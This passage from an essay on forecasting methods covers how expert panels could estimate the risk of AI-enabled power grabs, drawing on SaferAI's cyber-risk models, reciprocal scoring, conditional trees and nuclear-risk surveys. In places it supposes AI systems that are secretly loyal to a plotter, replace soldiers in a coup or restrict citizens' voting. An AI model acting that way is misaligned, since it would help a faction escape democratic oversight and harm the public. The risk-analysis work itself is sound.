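| AI also replaces most soldiers | 10% | 16% | 50% | 0.80% |

The total is 1.04%. A single threshold would have given 0.8%, since the average chances of an attempt and of success across the whole 40% are still 10% and 20%. That figure is lower because multiplying the averages does not account for attempts being more common where they are more likely to succeed.

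A general who thinks a coup would probably fail usually won't attempt one, so the second factor depends on the third. It would make sense to ask political scientists how likely an attempt is to succeed before asking how likely anyone is to make one.

A stronger objection is that the division may be impossible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts. Participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both AI and the field in which it might do harm, and said that such people are very rare. A political scientist who imagines today's chatbots when asked about AI that replaces soldiers will give a useless answer, however much they know about coups. So besides supplying a probability, the AI researchers would have to brief the political scientists on what each level of AI could and couldn't do, and answer their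 questions, before anyone estimated the second and third factors.

### SaferAI's cyber-risk models

The best existing example of eliciting a risk one factor at a time concerns hacking. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from simple phishing to espionage by a state. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected yearly damage from each kind of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

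They then split the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the attackers have completed the previous one, so multiplying the estimates gives the overall chance of success even though the steps aren't independent.

SaferAI's researchers described each hypothetical AI model to the experts by the hardest benchmark task it could solve, as in the earlier malware workshop. They used about five tasks of increasing difficulty and got an estimate of each factor for each level of AI. A panel on power grabs could instead use short descriptions of what AI can do for a plotter at each level. It would still need AI researchers to estimate how likely each level is. SaferAI could skip this step because anyone can look up a current model's benchmark scores.

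The work was slow. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave about 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, for a single model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Language models playing the role of experts supplied the estimates for the other models.

The two sets of answers for the ransomware model show how the choice of factors affects the result. The language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After the researchers multiplied the factors, the humans' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language models' estimate. The three factors for a power grab are all probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, so the experts' answers might vary less, although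 small probabilities can still differ by a factor of a hundred.

SaferAI could also check its starting values in a way that a power-grab panel mostly couldn't. In one test in the methodology paper, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but it suggests that specialists know enough about the steps of an ordinary cyberattack to notice a bad number. A scholar of coups might notice a false figure for how often past attempts succeeded, but nobody has the experience to do the same for attempts with AI soldiers.

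### Keeping each expert's answers together

Suppose two political scientists estimate the chance that leaders attempt a power grab once the capability exists, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. One expects reckless leaders and strong institutions, and answers 0.9 and 0.1. The other expects cautious leaders and weak institutions, and answers 0.1 and 0.9. Both therefore put the chance of a successful power grab at 9%. If the organisers average each factor before multiplying, they get 0.5 times 0.5, or 25%, which is nearly three times either expert's estimate.

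The mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the covariance of the two factors, which is −0.16 here. Averaging the factors first can also make the estimate too low. If one expert answers 0.9 for both factors and the other answers 0.1 for both, the mean of the products is 41%, but the product of the means is still 25%. Underestimates like this may be more common, since people who worry more about one global risk tend to worry more about others.

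The remedy is to multiply each expert's factors first and average the results afterwards. SaferAI's simulation does this by picking one expert at random, drawing every factor from that person's answers, calculating the total, and repeating the process many times. The results combine different experts' views without mixing two people's answers in one calculation.

A divided panel can follow this advice only in part, because no AI researcher has answered the political questions. It can keep each political scientist's two answers together and pair every AI researcher with every political scientist. Ten of each would give 100 possible answers. The pairing assumes that the chance of the capability arriving is unrelated to how people would respond to it, except through the capability levels that both groups use. This isn't quite true. Fast AI progress, for example, would leave courts and legislatures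 less time to prepare, so the organisers might also need to specify how quickly each level arrives.

Most current AI risk models assume that their factors are independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, who consider this "rarely justified". But *n* factors form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could be linked, so three factors have three pairs and ten have 45, which is too many to ask experts about. This is a good reason to keep a power-grab model short, even though more detail would make each factor easier to estimate. Murray and colleagues give another reason in their methodology paper: experts who estimate very narrow steps may each imagine a different route to the same outcome, and their combined answer may then describe no coherent scenario.

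### Choosing the panel

If both groups answer the whole question, the organisers can change the result by recruiting more of one group. Suppose AI researchers' estimates average 12% and political scientists' average 4%. With 30 AI researchers and 10 political scientists, the overall mean is 10%, and with the numbers reversed it is 6%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the main question about extinction from AI, so a merged median would mostly have reflected the superforecasters' views. The tournament's organisers published separate medians, as Hadshar's summary shows. Dividing the question so that each group estimates a different factor largely removes the problem, because neither group can outvote the other on its own factor.

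Within each group, the organisers should look for people who learned about the subject in different ways. The AI researchers might include some who build models, some who test them and some who have tried to deploy them in large organisations. The political scientists might include specialists in military coups, in elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power, and in how bureaucracies resist orders. The organisers could also ask each expert to name the three sources that most influenced their answer. If most of the panel names the same paper, readers should treat the panel as if it had far fewer members.

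People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse, and the difference could be large when only 9 of 43 invited experts accept, as in SaferAI's study. Asking everyone on the invitation list one quick question, such as whether they think the danger is above or below 1%, would show whether the volunteers are unusually worried. Weighting experts by their performance is another option, but it can't correct for leaving experts off the invitation list.

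### Publishing one number or the spread

The organisers should publish every expert's anonymous answers, because the spread shows what people disagree about. Suppose two experts estimate the whole chain:

| | Capability arrives | Attempt | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Second expert | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04% |

The two experts' results differ by a factor of 100, which is the product of differences of 1.25, 2 and 40. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of the disagreement is about whether institutions would stop an attempt, and only 5% is about AI progress. Murray and colleagues use the same arithmetic in their cyber models to work out how much each factor contributes to a change in risk. A pooled figure of 0.4% or 2% would not show where the experts disagree, and they might spend the discussion arguing about AI timelines.

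Murray and colleagues don't recommend using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so other experts could pinpoint where they disagree. For the ransomware model, the mean of the human experts' results was higher than at least three quarters of those results, so the mean alone gives a poor idea of the typical result.

Experts with very different probabilities may still agree about what to do. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give different totals and still rank the remedies in the same order. The two experts in the table might both think that requiring a second official to approve orders to armed drones would halve the chance of success. Each expert's total would then halve, and a government choosing between this rule and a weaker one wouldn't need to know whose total was right.

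A government deciding how much to spend needs a number, or at least a range. If it thinks the experts hold rival theories and has no reason to prefer one, it should use the mean of their whole-chain results, even though one very worried expert's estimate may account for most of it. The organisers should choose this rule before anyone answers and report the median alongside the mean. In the example with five experts, the mean is 8.5% and the median is 2%, a gap that would prompt readers to ask who had said 30% and why.

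## What can be checked before the event happens

If a panel estimates an 8.5% chance of a power grab by 2040 and none happens, we will have learned little about whether the estimate was right. An old survey about nuclear attacks illustrates this problem.

### A quiet decade

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 experts on weapons and national security, including former defence secretaries and arms inspectors. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the answers of the 85 who replied. Of these, 79 estimated the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world in the next ten years. Their average estimate was 29.2% and the median was 20%.

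No nuclear attack happened in the decade the experts were asked about. This refuted the four experts who had said 100%, but it is only weak evidence against the panel's average of 29%. A rival forecast of 3% would have implied a 97% chance of no attack, compared with the panel's 71%, so the outcome would favour the rival by 0.97/0.71, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should then put 58% on the rival. There was no attack in the following decade either, and if both forecasts had assumed the risk would stay the same, the ratio would now be about 1.9 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take almost a century without a nuclear attack.

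Smaller probabilities are even harder to tell apart. Suppose one expert puts the chance of some kind of event at 1% and another puts it at 3%. Each time the event fails to happen, the evidence favours the first expert by 0.99/0.97, or 1.02 to 1. The number of quiet questions needed to reach 20 to 1 is

*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.97) = 147.

The questions also have to be independent. A panel could ask about 147 countries in the same year, but if plotters everywhere would use the same few companies' AI systems, the outcomes would be strongly correlated. Even if the first expert is right and the true risk is 1%, there is only a 23% chance that 147 questions pass without an event. Each event favours the second expert by 3 to 1, and it takes about 54 more questions without an event to cancel that.

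Organisers who can't wait for 147 outcomes need other evidence. Calibration questions provide some, but several other checks apply more directly to the forecast.

### Coherence tests

Probabilities have to obey some rules whatever happens. A power grab within ten years can't be less likely than one within five, and a power grab in France can't be more likely than one somewhere in Europe. In a coherence test, researchers ask experts for several related probabilities and check whether the answers break any of these rules.

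Breaking a rule is a mistake that organisers can prove without waiting for the outcome. Suppose an expert gives a power grab an 8% chance and, on a different page, gives the absence of one a 98% chance. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 106%. Taking three points off each gives 5% and 95%, and this improves the total Brier score whatever happens:

| | Score of 8% and 98% | Score of 5% and 95% |
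|---|---|---|
| No power grab | 0.0068 | 0.0050 |
| Power grab | 1.8068 | 1.8050 |

The improvement is real but tiny, because the test says nothing about whether the risk is nearer 5% or 50%.

A more useful test is to ask for a probability both directly and in parts. An expert might put the chance of a power grab by 2040 at 4%, the chance that AI becomes capable enough by then at 40%, and the chance of a power grab if it does at 20%. The last two answers imply a chance of at least 8%, which contradicts the first. The organisers can't tell which answer is wrong, but they can ask the expert to reconsider all three.

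Lugar's panel passes a simple test of this kind on nuclear attacks. Its average for five years was 16.4%, and two such periods in a row would give 1 − 0.836², or 30%, very close to its ten-year average of 29.2%. The answers on chemical weapons look odder. The median was 15% for a deadly terrorist attack within five years and also 15% within ten, which would leave no risk at all in the second five. (Slightly fewer people answered the ten-year question, so it's possible that no individual made this mistake.)

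*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey that excluded 72 of 1,479 participants for giving logically impossible percentiles on at least two of ten questions. This is a sensible way to remove careless respondents, but it won't settle a serious disagreement, because someone who says 0.01% and someone who says 30% can both be coherent. Experts who see related questions side by side can also make their answers consistent without thinking harder about the subject, so organisers should spread the questions out.

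### Predicting another group's answers

Reciprocal scoring, the main subject of Karger and colleagues' paper, is meant to give people a reason to work hard on a question that will never resolve. Organisers recruit forecasters with good records, split them into groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one.

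The online survey tested this on questions that did resolve. Participants forecast outcomes such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather about three and a half weeks ahead. The researchers randomly told some that the most accurate would win $100, and others, the reciprocal group, that the prize depended on matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win only by lottery. The typical person in the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the typical person offered the accuracy prize, and both beat the lottery group by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. On a second measure, which scored each person's whole range of percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy-prize group.

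Rewarding participants for guessing what a superforecaster will say works when they can find relevant information. If the question is about the weather in New York, they can look up a forecast. No such forecast exists for a power grab, so they may look for whatever number the other participants are likely to have seen.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a game in which three people win a prize only if they give the same number. They could all do serious research and agree on 500 million pandemic deaths in the next century, or do none and agree on zero. Once they all answer zero, none of them gains by changing their answer. In the paper's model, they can avoid this if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the research, and expects that research to lead everyone to the same answer. Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters still disagreed after spending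 eight weeks together on AI risk, so a power-grab panel can't count on research leading to agreement.

The prize can also pull honest people away from their own view. In a version of the paper's model, a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight *a* and about the prize with weight *b* does best to report

(*a* × own estimate + *b* × expected answer of the others) / (*a* + *b*).

An expert who thinks the probability is 2%, expects the others to say 10%, and cares equally about being close to both numbers should report 6%. Private information causes a similar problem. An employee who has seen plans to build secretly loyal AI would be better off leaving them out of the forecast, since the other group doesn't know about them.

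About ten months before the online survey, the researchers had tried the method on a question whose answer couldn't be checked. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for that year had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which could later be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The teams may still have ranked the policies well, and some later research supports parts of the ranking. But the misses on total deaths show that two careful groups can agree on a policy's effect while sharing a mistaken picture of the epidemic. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted that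 their reported estimates had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for catastrophes, but acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. It looks like a reasonable way to pay members of a power-grab panel for their effort, but the agreement it produces is weak evidence that their answer is right.

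### Early indicators chosen in advance

Experts can also name in advance the events that would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee described events, with dates such as 2030 or 2050, that would make extinction look more or less likely, and gave a new probability of extinction for each event if it happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of linked events with a probability at each branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

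Forecasting questions can be judged by their value of information, which is how much the answer should be expected to change a forecaster's belief. A useful indicator has a fair chance of happening and would change the estimate substantially if it did. Suppose an expert puts the risk of a power grab at 4%. One indicator has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 20%. Another has a 0.1% chance and would raise it to 80%. Measured by variance, which is one of several options, learning whether the first happens would remove about 7% of the expert's uncertainty on average, compared with only 1.5% for the second.

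Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and the ten most popular suitable AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten website questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. These results are less impressive than they sound because people pick the website questions for their own interest, and nobody had designed those questions as signs of extinction. The raters also spent at most a minute on each forecast.

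One of the best-scoring indicators, which McCaslin and colleagues call "administrative disempowerment", would suit a panel on power grabs almost unchanged. It resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as stopping at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. In the superforecasters' ratings, it would remove 3.6% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best website question. It would presumably remove much more of their uncertainty about power grabs. But by the time AI systems are keeping 5% of adults from voting, a power grab may be well under way, so a panel would also want earlier signs, such as an army removing the requirement for a human to approve an AI system's orders.

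Value of information measures how much forecasters expect an indicator to change their forecasts. If they are wrong about which events lead to a power grab, a high-scoring indicator will mislead them all. Indicators still allow a later check on whether forecasters are consistent. For example, an expert who said an event would raise their forecast from 4% to 20%, but stays at 4% after it happens, has to explain why.

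### When the condition comes true

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) comes close to providing this check. It reports forecasts from 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

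Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. When the institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. The institute could therefore establish at once that the forecast of when AI would reach it was wrong by at least five years. The 1.5% is still as hard to check as before. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, this will favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.01 to 1.

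Experts who still believed their conditional forecast should have moved to about 1.5% once they learned the result. A later survey suggests that forecasters in general didn't. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists about a similar but slightly more broadly defined epidemic in 2028, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median forecast was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, and some people may have thought that new safeguards had lowered the risk. But people may also exaggerate how much a future event would change their minds, then find reasons to discount it when it happens. If so, the indicators in conditional trees are less informative than they appear.

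Parry and colleagues were mainly interested in an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly gave some of them access to language models as well as the internet. Before the results came in, the forecasters estimated how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
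|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models did not measurably help, and the people who knew the laboratory work best made the worst forecasts. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also converged, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the result, so some of this may be the conformity that Sackman criticized in Delphi panels.

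A panel on power grabs could copy this design. Researchers might test how often AI systems refuse plainly unlawful orders from an official, or how often military officers in an exercise notice that an AI adviser is secretly loyal to someone else. Panellists would forecast the result and write down how each possible result would change their probability of a power grab. Such experiments would test some of the panel's reasons within months, but they can't reproduce a real crisis, and an expert could always object that they left out the most important factor.

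Conditional forecasts can also mislead anyone who takes them as claims about cause and effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting Covid deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster might expect more deaths with the mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, countries that pass laws against AI-enabled coups may be the ones most at risk of them. The paper's solution is to ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same.

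### The case against publishing a number

Even with all these checks, some researchers think governments would be better off without such probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case about the risk of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar past cases, as car insurers do, or calculate from a reliable theory, which works partly for asteroid impacts. Without either, the forecaster can only point to a record of good forecasts on other subjects. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, and they doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to it.

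They add that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One forecaster reports them exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster scores better.

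Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which events happen has a much larger effect than the difference between them. Their methods also differ on only one event in a hundred, because the others are not rare enough. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough with either rule. That is still far too many for a panel, but a forecasting website could collect them over several years.

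Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and "our experts said 10%" isn't a reason. This objection applies fully to a power grab, because the measures against one could limit companies, armies and elected leaders. It is a good argument for publishing the panel's reasoning with its probability estimate, which the two also want forecasters to do.

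Their objection about past cases is weaker for power grabs than for extinction. They accept that forecasters can handle political surprises such as the Arab Spring by comparing them with loosely similar events, and there have been hundreds of coups to compare with. But nobody can show from past cases how far the comparison with coups still holds once AI can replace soldiers.

### Belief and plausibility

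*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes asking for more than one number, to separate randomness from ignorance. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and have to estimate the chance of a star on the next roll.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. At most four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two comes from the three sides you haven't seen. You might give a single probability of 1/3, since a third of the sides you have seen have stars, but that number wouldn't show how much of the die is unknown.

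For a catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn shows how the sceptical and concerned groups in the eight-week study could agree about the evidence for an AI catastrophe and still give very different probabilities:

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
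| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

These divisions are invented, since nobody asked the two groups for them. The probability is the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. If the real answers looked like this, the groups should stop arguing about how AI might cause a catastrophe and discuss what would prevent one.

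The last column depends on a debatable rule, though. Another simple rule, splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, would turn the same answers into about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group.

Combining experts' answers is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the experts' agreement on a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The remaining 29% is conflict. One standard rule treats the conflict as ignorance and leaves the Belief at 3%. Another discards it and rescales the rest, which raises the Belief to 4.2%. Lohn admits that having several rules with such varied results is an important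 shortcoming.

Lohn also concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they may be less accurate because people have had less practice with them. The practical advice is only to keep asking for a probability and add two questions about how strong the evidence is for and against the event. A power-grab panel could easily do this, and the answers would help distinguish an expert who says 4% after finding strong obstacles from one who says 4% with little evidence to go on.

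### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to decide what to do. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a power grab, which the government would pay $200 billion to avoid. The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance is above 1%, because half of 1% of $200 billion is $1 billion. Critics can therefore tell from whether the government buys it whether it is acting as if the risk were above or below 1%, even if it never writes down a probability.

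The same applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that someone who distrusts all estimates of the risk can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Leaving out the numbers would also hide disagreement. On the five-year question in Lugar's survey, six experts put the chance of a nuclear attack at or near zero and nine put it at 50% or more. All 15 could probably have signed a statement that the danger was serious and deserved more attention. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras reviews that survey among other, widely differing estimates of nuclear risk, and asks whether studying the risk could help policymakers even if nobody ever determines it precisely. One way it could help, it seems, is by showing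 how much experts differ and why.

Still, the reply supports something narrower than publishing an estimate of "8.5%". Deciding on the safeguard requires only a judgment about whether the risk is above 1%. A panel could report how many members think it is and what would change their minds, without giving a more precise figure than anyone can justify.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published estimate can be distorted when others repeat it, and it can influence later forecasts. Lugar suggested that the combined ten-year risk of an attack with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons might be as high as 70%, although the survey hadn't asked the experts for a combined figure. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory that catalogued later uses of the survey, lists a news post from the same month by the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, whose link refers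 to a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act". Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who earn prizes for predicting each other's answers to start from the medians of earlier tournaments, and forecasters of power grabs could likewise start from Davidson's 10%.

Publishing an estimate may also change the risk. Lugar had co-written the law that paid for securing Soviet weapons, and he hoped the survey would strengthen such efforts. If it did, and the extra security stopped an attack, the 29% estimate could have been right in 2005 even though no attack happened. Similarly, a panel's warning about power grabs might lead a government to adopt safeguards, and if those worked, the panel would look alarmist.

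A low probability with no stated assumptions can mislead, since it may be low only because the forecaster expects people to act. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if everyone is sure we would deflect an asteroid, the chance of a collision is close to zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to prepare. Organisers can partly deal with this by asking for two probabilities, one with new safeguards and one without. In the biological study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

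Warnings about coups can make coups more likely. A president who reads that the head of an AI company has a 10% chance of seizing power might take emergency powers first and cite the panel's forecast as the reason. Forecasts that a coup would succeed are even more dangerous, because soldiers in past coups wanted to be on the winning side. If a respected panel announced that a named general would probably succeed, it could help persuade the officers whose cooperation the general needed. A panel would do better to publish probabilities for types of country and plot, and to give any figures about particular people only to those responsible for preventing coups.
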